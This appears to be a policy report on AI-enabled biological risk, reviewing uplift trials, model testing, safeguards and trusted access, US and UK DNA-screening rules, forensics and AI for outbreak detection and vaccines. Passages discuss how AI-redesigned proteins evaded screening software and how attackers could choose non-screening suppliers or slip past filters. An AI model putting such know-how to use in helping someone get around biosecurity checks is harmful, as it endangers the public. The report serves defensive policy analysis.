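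A model can score highly on tests and still fall well short of helping someone build a working weapon. In one test, Anthropic asked participants to plan a catastrophic biological attack with the help of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the company's assessment, no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both much improved by the model and credibly executable. The model tended to propose overcomplicated approaches and couldn't reliably distinguish practical ideas from impractical ones.

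### Trials can't keep up with the models

METR notes that developers released four new frontier models while the novices were still in the laboratory. The results came out in February 2026, and by that autumn the models in the trial were more than a year old. The study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The organiser thought skilled staff were harder to find than money, and proposed running a large trial every six months to check whether the quicker tests were still reliable.

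That schedule suits a model that stays on its developer's machines, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial goes badly. It suits an openly released model poorly, because the developer can't recall it.

The known trials with 2026 models, including Anthropic's with Claude Mythos Preview, tested only planning. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared how much the company's model Beam and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices write a laboratory plan. Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material" uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and had one significant outlier. This wording is too confident, because such a sample is a reason to call the result inconclusive. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

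Other tests of 2026 models suggest that they still lack an experienced scientist's judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely picked the right next step. The researchers reworked any tasks that proved too easy, which lowered the scores, but the test is still a useful check on the near-perfect marks that models now get on other tests.

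When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed they had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply that hint, but a novice probably couldn't. If this pattern holds outside drug discovery and genomics, trained people will get more out of the same model, and a trial that recruits only novices will miss the larger effect.

### How large is the risk?

Sceptics emphasise that knowing how to make a biological agent is different from being able to make one. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a dangerous agent takes more than following a recipe, and according to the article, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why an experiment failed. Legitimate scientists seem to have a similar experience. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered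 in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. An attacker also needs materials and equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. Many scientists think that current precautions are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the case for such a barrier lumps different skills together. Handling small volumes of liquid or keeping a sample clean takes days or weeks to learn, while learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has written about takes years. They believe the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, and point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter a biological engineering competition each year.

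The 2025 trial partly supports both sides. Basic skill is a weaker barrier than many people assumed, but the need to combine skills is still a strong one. More than half of the novices with only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder, so Jia and colleagues are right that beginners can pick up basic techniques quickly. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the whole sequence, even though they worked in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked. The competition's students also have teammates and supervisors, and an attacker working alone would have neither.

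Automated laboratories could weaken that barrier even if nobody gets better at laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists them among its concerns, because a machine that carries out written instructions replaces some of the skill that the novices lacked. The risk will depend partly on whether the laboratories and their suppliers check who their customers are.

Even a large effect in the laboratory wouldn't raise the danger by the same amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely given that result. This is only a forecast, and some of the same forecasters had greatly overestimated how many people would finish the 2025 trial. But a smaller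 increase makes sense, since most people who could make a pathogen don't want to.

The largest gap in the evidence is how much AI helps trained biologists, which no published laboratory trial appears to have tested. This matters because Anthropic's most worrying judgement in 2026 was about well-resourced attackers, who could hire biologists. METR explains that such a trial would be difficult because experts are harder to recruit than students, success at something new is hard to define, and the work itself could produce dangerous knowledge. The organiser wanted pilot studies to begin at once because the methods will take several attempts to get right.

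## How do programmes try to prevent AI-assisted biological misuse?

Programmes try to stop misuse when a developer tests a model, when a user asks it for help, when somebody orders DNA, and when police or intelligence officers learn of a plot. In the UK and the US, testing and safeguards depend mostly on AI companies' cooperation. Governments have gone further on DNA orders. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy that binds federally funded researchers, though it won't fully apply until October 2027. Britain's guidance was still voluntary. Neither government has good evidence on how much AI helps trained biologists, so both have to guess which measures matter most.

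### Testing models before release

*Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, a job advert from the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the summer of 2026, describes how AISI turns questions that are too vague to test, such as whether a model could help somebody start an outbreak, into ones it can answer. AISI's team, which includes virologists, bacteriologists, engineers and behavioural scientists, designs the test, decides what counts as a good answer and arranges for experts to review the results.

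A team designing a test might start with a skill an attacker would need and probably lack, such as working out why an experiment failed. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience named live troubleshooting as one way a chatbot could help. The team could then write questions about failed experiments on harmless organisms and have specialists mark the model's answers. A virologist still has to judge whether a high score means useful help or just plausible-sounding text.

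AISI briefs senior government decision-makers and what it calls trusted partners, and works directly with developers. The public sees much less, mainly through an annual report on trends in frontier AI, first published in December 2025. This secrecy is partly justified, because a detailed list of what a model got right could guide an attacker, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the tests were hard enough or whether anyone acted on the results.

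If a model does worryingly well, British law doesn't require anyone to act. AISI can tell the developer and ministers, and the developer then follows its own policy. Developers usually strengthen filters, monitor more closely and tighten security around the model's weights rather than cancelling the release. OpenAI, for example, released both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 after giving them its "High" rating for biological risk. UK legislation was at a very early stage in July 2026, when the government planned to spend the next year scoping options, including on AI-enabled biological capabilities. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice counts biological weapons among them.

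The Treasury did not say how much of AISI's extra £120 million is for biology. AISI advertises specialist salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, enough to pay about ten of the most senior specialists for a year. This expense helps to explain why testers prefer on-screen questions to laboratory trials.

CAISI, the American testing centre, has even less money and also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins set out the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's view that CAISI should first decide which outcomes would be worst, with pandemics at the top, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and only then write tests for those capabilities. Developers already run dozens of slow and expensive biological tests, and Hopkins thought that copying this approach would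 be hard to sustain and could draw attention towards lesser risks.

This is good advice for such a small agency, but attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters would rank low on a list headed by pandemics. The letters infected 22 people, killed five and put 32,000 on preventive antibiotics, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Attacks on that scale are probably more likely than a man-made pandemic, so someone other than CAISI would have to watch for them.

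Hopkins also wanted CAISI to test a few specialised biological models, even though they are much smaller than chatbots. Evo 2, the largest when she wrote, took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train. That is less than a quarter of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about 2% of California's threshold. She proposed choosing which models to test by their size, the kind of biological data they were trained on, and how easily they work with other systems.

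### Safeguards and trusted access

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that check questions and answers, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. They pay for these safeguards themselves, while public money pays for AISI to test how well the safeguards work.

Attackers are hard to detect because their questions can look like anyone else's. Rose told the Lords committee that they might resemble a PhD student's until late in a project. Attackers are also so rare that even an accurate filter will mostly stop innocent people. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, of which ten come from somebody planning harm. A filter that blocks 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others would stop nine or ten harmful questions and about 5,000 harmless ones. Many of those 5,000 would come from people who study dangerous diseases,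 including vaccine developers.

Trusted access is meant to reduce this problem. The developer gives vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer restrictions and keeps the full restrictions for everyone else. The 2025 laboratory trial needed a similar arrangement because its participants used models without the usual biology filters. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was working out how to give vetted institutions fuller access for biological research, and Anthropic's stricter safeguards allow exemptions for approved users. AIBL would probably need an exemption too, since it is supposed to use both companies' models to study pathogens.

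A sensible scheme would vet an institution once instead of questioning its scientists about every prompt. The developer would check what the institution does and who supervises the work, then unlock only what the project needs. It would keep records and withdraw access if something looked wrong. Researchers would also need a quick way to appeal, because a two-week wait is little better than a refusal.

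Hopkins would apply the same idea to the data used to train biological models. Most data would stay open, while more sensitive sets would require proof of identity or formal accreditation. Scientists already accept similar checks from GISAID, an international database of influenza sequences that verifies who its users are. Hopkins wanted CAISI to identify the few datasets that could contribute to a pandemic and make controlled access to them a condition of federal funding. The British government has published guidance on protecting genomic data and plans to review whether to put that guidance into law.

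Governments can also pay for secure computers on which approved researchers use sensitive models and data. Hopkins praised plans for a secure tier of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives scientists access to computing. As of 2025, Congress had not fully funded the programme. Without such public help, vetting will favour large universities with compliance departments. Small companies and laboratories in poor countries may struggle to qualify, even if they are closest to an outbreak.

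Vetting establishes who someone is but does not show what they will do. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who would have passed almost any check. AI may also help trained people most, so a dishonest insider with an unrestricted model could be more dangerous than a novice who gets past a filter.

Filters and vetting do little to prevent misuse of openly released models. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that China's AI industry is more open-source than America's and therefore harder to govern in this way. If an open model is nearly as capable as the best closed ones, trusted access inconveniences honest scientists, while a determined attacker can use the open model instead. So the case for trusted access is strongest while closed models are clearly more capable than open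 ones.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A biological design on a computer cannot cause harm until somebody makes it. Laboratories can order custom DNA and RNA (together called nucleic acids) from suppliers online, or make them on a benchtop machine. Piers Millett, who runs an organisation that offers a free screening tool, told the Lords committee that governments are much better placed to intervene when digital information becomes biological material than before that point.

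In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company supplies synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers screen orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier investigates the customer, institution and intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match alone proves little, because a laboratory developing a vaccine may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. Staff might look up the laboratory, ask what the material is for and speak to a supervisor. If the answers don't make sense, they can refuse the order and report it.

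Hindustan Times reported that researchers found some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening companies' software in computer tests, and that the companies issued fixes before the study appeared in October 2025.

Suppliers generally want screening to be compulsory. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, and Gammack points out that a company that skips it may win the business instead. Rose had also heard from suppliers that it is easier to ask customers intrusive questions if the law requires it.

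AI companies also want compulsory screening. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require it. In the letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduced, they also asked for compulsory record-keeping. The companies are probably sincere, but the proposal suits them because, as ChinaTalk observes, the burden would fall on DNA suppliers and cost AI developers little. Biologists and national security experts also signed, which is better evidence that the idea is sound.

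### From American guidance to American rules

Concern about mail-order DNA is older than modern AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material. Companies began developing screening software a few years later, and its use was voluntary for most of the next two decades.

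The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) in April 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. The framework required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department web page. Compliance was largely based on suppliers' own statements that they screened.

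President Trump's order on biological research, signed on 5 May 2025, told agencies to revise or replace the DNA screening framework by early August. The AI Action Plan followed in July and called for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. The government missed the August deadline by 15 months, leaving the rules unclear in the meantime. On 2 October, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter standard would start on 13 October, requiring suppliers to flag sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble. The government had not published the promised guidance on how to do this.

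The replacement came on 5 November. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) with NIST-verified software. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that the software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

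An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a university would have good reason to check what its scientists are buying.

| | UK guidance | US framework of 2024 | US policy of November 2026 | US Senate bill S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Suppliers and users | Federally funded life scientists | Federally funded life scientists, and suppliers that want to sell to them | All gene synthesis suppliers |
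| How anyone knows that a supplier screens | No compulsory check | Mostly the supplier's own word | NIST verifies the software and tests suppliers | Commerce Department would write the rules |
| Legal force in early December 2026 | None | Replaced | Condition of funding, phased in until October 2027 | Not passed |

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, gives three American experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but he found some of its key wording vague and expected it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it covers only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back the many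 machines already in use but are not required to.

The policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This is odd, because a federally funded scientist has already been through an employer's checks and a private buyer may not have been through any.

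A law could close the gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and pass them early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills, because unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends. California has considered its own bill, but Gammack worries that differing state rules would be easy to avoid.

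Uncertain funding is another weakness. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers' defences, all "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted whether the money would arrive in time. If NIST can't verify enough screening software, the government will have to delay the policy or leave scientists with too few places to buy DNA.

The May 2025 order also covered risky experiments, and the White House issued a separate policy on high-risk research in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting such work. Universities will therefore have to supervise how their scientists use materials as well as what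 they buy.

### Britain's voluntary guidance

The British government has published screening guidance for suppliers and users, and has surveyed them on whether they follow it. In July 2026 it planned to decide within a year whether to make the guidance law. More than a year earlier, Tony Blair and William Hague (2025) had proposed in *A New National Purpose* that every British laboratory and company buying synthetic DNA be legally required to use a supplier that screens.

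Placing the duty on buyers makes sense for Britain. Millett told the Lords that only a few companies make DNA in the UK and that, as far as he knew, all of them were already discussing how to screen. British scientists can also order from abroad, where a rule for British suppliers wouldn't apply. Millett suggested copying the American approach by attaching the duty to research funding, which would be quicker than legislation. This approach would have the same gap as the American policy, but Britain could close it later by law.

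Any national screening rule can fail if an attacker finds a foreign supplier that doesn't screen. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which calls for the US and China to discuss screening in their AI talks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, has more confidence in market pressure, because many foreign suppliers may screen without a treaty if they have to do so to sell to American laboratories. That argument is persuasive for large exporters, but a small supplier with only local customers would have no such incentive.

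A supplier also sees only its own orders, so it can't tell what a customer has bought or tried to buy elsewhere. The AI Action Plan called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. In her guide to the plan, Hopkins suggested that an independent body hold the information so that competitors couldn't see one another's orders. She thought Congress would probably have to fund this body.

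### Police, intelligence and forensics

The new American policy should help police learn of plots, because verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Before the British government set up its Biosecurity Leadership Council, scientists with concerns could use an anonymous Metropolitan Police tip line, but Millett told the Lords that the threshold for calling it was quite high. A researcher whose colleague asks awkward questions may not want to accuse anyone of terrorism, so he valued the council as a way for scientists to raise such worries informally.

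Border checks are less promising. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that American interceptions of biological material have depended more on luck than on planning. Border agents can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and a tube of lab-made genetic material can look the same as a harmless one.

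Britain spends fairly little on this kind of prevention. In the year to July 2026, the government put just over £5 million into projects in 52 countries, or about £100,000 per country, to keep weapons-related materials and skills from people who might misuse them. Funding has also been unreliable. Millett said the budget for such work had almost disappeared between the biosecurity strategies of 2018 and 2023.

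Forensic scientists try to establish whether an organism came from nature or a laboratory and, if possible, which laboratory. The UK Microbial Forensics Consortium has given its member laboratories a shared analysis tool, drafted common procedures and, with Canadian help, completed a first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering. The government has also commissioned £1.5 million of research. The consortium expects to reach a basic working capability in 2027, so Britain can't yet rely on it in an emergency.

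Attribution can work, as when Britain and four European allies identified a lethal toxin, epibatidine, in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and publicly blamed Russia for his poisoning. But an outbreak is harder to attribute than that case, which involved a known substance, a single victim and an obvious suspect. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat, and investigators showed only later that the victims had been downwind of a military plant. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the FBI took almost seven years to name Bruce Ivins as the culprit, and a panel of the US National Academies found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

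According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concluded that American methods for tracing a biological attack to its source have improved since 2001, but that the country is still not fully ready to identify an attacker. The commission feared that AI could design organisms that defeat current methods, though it thought AI could also improve those methods. DNA suppliers' records may be just as useful, because investigators who find synthetic DNA in a sample could ask who ordered it. American suppliers must keep records for eight years, which would only just have covered the investigation into the 2001 anthrax attacks.

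Deterrence depends on the attacker expecting to be caught and caring about it. Blair and Hague wanted NATO countries to agree in advance on a collective response to a biological attack, so that a hostile state would know what to expect. A terrorist who is willing to die has much less to lose than a government with territory, trade and armed forces, even though developing a biological weapon can carry a life sentence in Britain. Better forensics will therefore deter states more than individuals, whereas model safeguards and DNA screening are aimed mostly at individuals.

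### How much do the layers stop together?

Each of these measures will miss some attempts, but several used together can stop most of them. The following calculation, based on assumed figures, shows how.

Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, has published targets for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose the industry just meets both targets, and an attacker picks a supplier at random. Screening then stops 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of attempts. Suppose also that model safeguards stop 50% and that police or intelligence officers stop 30%. (Testing models stops nobody directly, but it helps developers to improve their safeguards.)

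If the three layers work independently, about 10% of attempts get past all of them (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.7), compared with 28% that get past the best single layer.

But the layers probably don't fail independently. Someone skilled enough to manage without a chatbot's help is probably also better at deceiving a supplier and avoiding the police. Suppose 80 of the 100 attempts come from less capable people and 20 from more capable ones. In the table, each layer has the same average success rate as before.

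| | 80 less capable attempts | 20 more capable attempts | All 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Screening stops | 85% | 20% | 72% |
| Police or intelligence officers stop | 35% | 10% | 30% |
| Attempts that get past all three | 3 | 13 | 16 |

Now 16 attempts get through instead of 10, and about four-fifths of them come from the more capable group, who are also the most likely to succeed in the laboratory. An official who checked each layer separately would find nothing wrong, because the averages have not changed.

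Screening is less effective when attackers can choose their supplier deliberately. If every attacker could identify a supplier that doesn't screen, screening would stop nobody and 35 of the 100 attempts would get through, even though 80% of suppliers screened well. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Similarly, an attacker who can try a second random supplier after a refusal has a 48% chance of getting past one of them, compared with 28% on a single attempt. Reporting a refusal therefore does more good than only turning the customer away.

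Governments can also create shared weaknesses. NIST will maintain one list of dangerous sequences for all verified screening software. This should improve the worst systems, but every system could miss a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. CAISI, which tests AI models, is also part of NIST, so a single budget cut could weaken both AI testing and DNA screening.

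## How do programmes use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines?

AI helps most with identifying the cause of an outbreak from a sample and designing a vaccine or treatment against it. It can do much less to speed up human trials, manufacturing and approval, which take up most of the wait for a vaccine. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL) will start with detection and countermeasures, so its results will depend heavily on the agencies and companies that handle those later stages.

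### What AIBL is for

The Cabinet Office plans to give AIBL, an independent non-profit, a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. It wants the lab to have enough autonomy to move as fast as a company. It also hopes philanthropists will add to the public money, though it named no donors. As far as published documents show, nobody had announced a director, site or opening date by early December 2026.

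AIBL's first two tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up countermeasures. Neither involves stopping people from misusing AI models, although ministers presented the lab partly as an answer to AI-enabled threats. In HM Treasury's announcement, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the whole package would keep Britain "one step ahead of those who seek to use AI to do us harm". Hindustan Times reported that the lab had a second objective of ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the Cabinet Office gave it no such task. AIBL's broader mission includes prevention, so it may take on some of this work later.

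The money for the National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which includes the lab, may not all be new. In July the UK government announced £115 million for defences against AI threats, covering biological security and autonomous agents, and in October the Treasury didn't say whether the two overlapped.

### Why start with outbreaks?

Defences against outbreaks work whatever the cause, which helps because officials often can't tell at first whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Hospitals also use a general surveillance system every winter, which teaches staff to run it and exposes its faults, whereas a system designed only to detect attacks might go decades without a real test.

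Such defences still act only after people have been exposed. Harvard University's Belfer Center considers outbreak detection "too reactive" for AI-enabled risks because health systems often detect a threat only once it is already spreading. It suggests that AI, sewage monitoring, air sampling and genetic sequencing could shorten the delay. These methods can't eliminate it, because a pathogen has to be present before they can detect it.

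The value of speed depends on the disease. Anthrax doesn't normally spread between people, so everyone an attack will infect may have breathed it in before the first patient reaches a doctor. Fast detection then helps only if doctors can treat the others in time. Speed matters far more with a contagious disease, because most victims catch it later. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2024 that COVID-19 vaccines would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths by the end of 2021 if they had been ready within 100 days, though millions of other people would still have died.

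### Where AIBL fits among existing agencies

AIBL will develop tools, while older agencies hold the samples, run the secure laboratories and have the authority to act on an alert.

| Body | What it does now | How it might use AIBL's work |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) | Tracks infectious disease in people | To spot unusual organisms in hospital and sewage samples |
| Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) | Tracks disease in animals and plants | To judge which animal viruses could infect people |
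| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Researches defences against biological weapons | To tell engineered organisms from natural ones |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Approves medicines and vaccines | To decide what evidence to require for AI-designed medicines |

The handover from AIBL to these agencies could easily go wrong. If AIBL wrote a program to detect unfamiliar viruses, UKHSA would have to run it alongside its existing system for a winter, compare the results and decide who responds to alerts at the weekend. The UK government admits that it has often been too risk-averse about adopting new technology. It now favours grading tools by how ready they are for daily operation, as well as by whether they work in principle.

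AIBL will also need data. Government departments have a catalogue of 49 important pathogen datasets, with more than 70 to follow, and a policy of sharing data by default. But AIBL will sit outside government, and hospital samples contain patients' DNA as well as microbes'. Somebody will have to decide which data the lab may access and which it may send to an American company's servers.

Other small projects will compete for the agencies' attention. The Biosecurity Frontiers competition alone is expected to fund five to seven projects with a total of up to £2 million, according to UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats*.

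Most of the new money for biological defence is going into buildings. The UK government defines a National Biosecurity Centre as a state-owned facility that Britain depends on for its biosecurity, that other countries also rely on, and that has the high-containment laboratories needed in an emergency. There will be three at first: APHA's at Weybridge in Surrey, Dstl's at Porton Down and UKHSA's at Harlow in Essex. They will get more than £1.83 billion, about 18 times AIBL's public funding. Weybridge accounts for £1 billion of that, Porton Down for £580 million and UKHSA's site for £250 million over this Parliament. (The government's July report put the last sum at Harwell, apparently by mistake, since UKHSA is moving its Porton and Colindale laboratories to Harlow.)

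AIBL needs these laboratories because scientists still have to test AI-designed vaccines against the live organism in a sealed room. Weybridge should have its first new facilities from 2027 but won't be complete until 2034, and in July 2026 Harlow's business case was still awaiting final approval. AIBL will therefore mostly depend on the agencies' existing laboratories for its first several years.

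### From a sample to an alert

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with severe pneumonia and the usual tests find nothing. Staff take a sample of fluid from the lungs and sequence all the genetic material in it, a method called metagenomic sequencing. Software filters out the patient's own DNA and compares the rest with known organisms. The doctor gets the result, and the hospital sends the microbial data to a UKHSA platform called mSCAPE, where analysts look for the same organism elsewhere. If the pattern worries them, they can alert other departments through the Biothreats Radar, which 14 departments and agencies use, and officials then decide what to do.

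Metagenomic sequencing can detect an organism nobody suspected, including one that somebody has altered, whereas an ordinary test detects only what it was designed to find. In an NHS project, sequencing gave patients a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. By July 2026, 18 NHS sites were setting up the service and eight large hospitals were sending data to mSCAPE. Last winter the system found a suspected cause of illness in more than 90% of about 900 samples. This is encouraging, but nearly all of these patients presumably had familiar infections. The UK government hasn't published how often the system raises false alarms or would miss a new virus.

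AI can speed up the sorting and comparing. UKHSA already uses AI tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might infect people. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that Google DeepMind is using AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that improves algorithms, to make pathogen sequencing faster and cheaper.

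But software, however fast, can only analyse samples that someone has taken. Suppose one infected person in 50 needs hospital treatment, and one in ten of those goes to a hospital that sequences samples. On average, about 500 people will have caught the disease before one of them provides a sample. Doubling the number of participating hospitals would cut that to about 250. If infections double every four days, officials would learn of the outbreak four days sooner, while doubling the speed of the analysis would save three or four hours.

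Sewage monitoring partly avoids this problem because it also detects infections in people who never see a doctor. UKHSA has set up collection at 31 sites and tested for 12 priority pathogens. However, sewage can't show who is ill or how badly, and these tests will miss any pathogen they don't target. The government plans to extend the monitoring to transport and hospitals, and to sample the air in crowded places.

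A more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms. If each of 30 sites produces one result a day and gives a false alarm on 1% of days, officials would get about 110 false alarms a year, or two a week. If they waited for alarms at the same site on two consecutive days, random errors would produce only about one false alarm a year. But waiting also delays the response to real threats. If the detector catches a real threat on only half of the days when it is present, officials who act on the first alarm will wait two days on average, while those who require two in a row will wait six. An outbreak that doubles every four days would double in size during the extra wait. In practice, the stricter rule would also prevent fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests, because a contaminated machine can give the same wrong result two days in a row.

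British officials faced this choice in 2022, when UKHSA found poliovirus in London sewage. The agency normally finds a few polioviruses each year, usually in isolated samples, shed by people who recently had a live vaccine abroad. The first of the related London samples dated from February. UKHSA declared a national incident in June, after repeated findings suggested that the virus was spreading, and in August the government offered boosters to London children aged one to nine. No cases of paralysis were found. Better software might have linked the samples sooner, but officials would still have needed several of them to be confident that the virus was spreading.

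Systems that rely on indirect signals can be very inaccurate. Google Flu Trends estimated US flu levels from web searches. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates were about twice the official figures, and Google later stopped publishing the estimates.

AIBL could make false alarms less disruptive by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. One odd result might justify retesting the sample and calling the ward, which takes an hour. Closing a school or restricting travel should require much stronger evidence. AI could carry out some of the quick checks, leaving analysts with fewer alarms to judge.

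### From a pathogen to a vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a good test of how much time AI could save, because the dates of its development are well known and the company worked about as fast as anyone has. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Where AI could save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 | Almost none here; possibly months for an unfamiliar virus |
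| Make and check the first doses | 13 January–16 March | 63 | Some planning and quality checks |
| Early human trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 | Choosing doses and analysing results |
| Large trial, up to its main results | 27 July–30 November | 126 | Choosing places where the disease is spreading |
| US emergency authorisation | 30 November–18 December | 18 | Some paperwork |
| **Total** | | **342** | |

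Design took less than 1% of the time and human trials took about three quarters. An AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Design was quick because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which part of the virus to target. AI should help more with poorly understood types of virus. It could also save time by choosing candidates less likely to fail, since a failure during early trials can cause months of delay.

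Trials are slow mainly because researchers must wait for volunteers to develop immunity, which computers cannot speed up, and then for some of them to catch the virus. In Moderna's trial, volunteers had two injections four weeks apart, and researchers began counting infections for the main result two weeks after the second. They then had to wait until there were enough infections to compare the vaccinated group with the others.

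A trial also has to be large enough to reveal side effects. Moderna and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines, began a late-stage trial of a bird flu vaccine in April 2026 with about 4,000 adults in the UK and the US. Even if all 4,000 received the vaccine, the trial would have a 67% chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. A simulation couldn't safely replace those volunteers, because scientists don't understand the immune system well enough to predict every rare reaction.

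Manufacturers can use AI to improve factory yields, but they still need equipment, ingredients and tests on each batch. Moderna opened a centre at Harwell in September 2025 that is designed to produce vaccines at scale in an emergency. Regulators already approved vaccines quickly in 2020 because they reviewed data as it arrived. The MHRA could save some time by agreeing beforehand what it will accept for an AI-designed product.

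AI can sometimes speed up the search for a treatment by identifying an existing drug that might work. In February 2020 the London company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. American regulators authorised it for emergency use in November, and a large British trial later found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients by about 13%. The suggestion came within weeks, but doctors still waited about nine months for trials to support it, even though the drug was already on the market.

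Under the 100 Days Mission, CEPI, the UK and others aim to have vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. On Moderna's timetable, even the early human trials would take longer than that, so scientists would have to do much of the work beforehand. They can develop and test a vaccine against one virus in a family, then adapt it when a related virus appears and rely partly on the earlier safety results. The UK is leading two research groups for the World Health Organization that cover five priority virus families.

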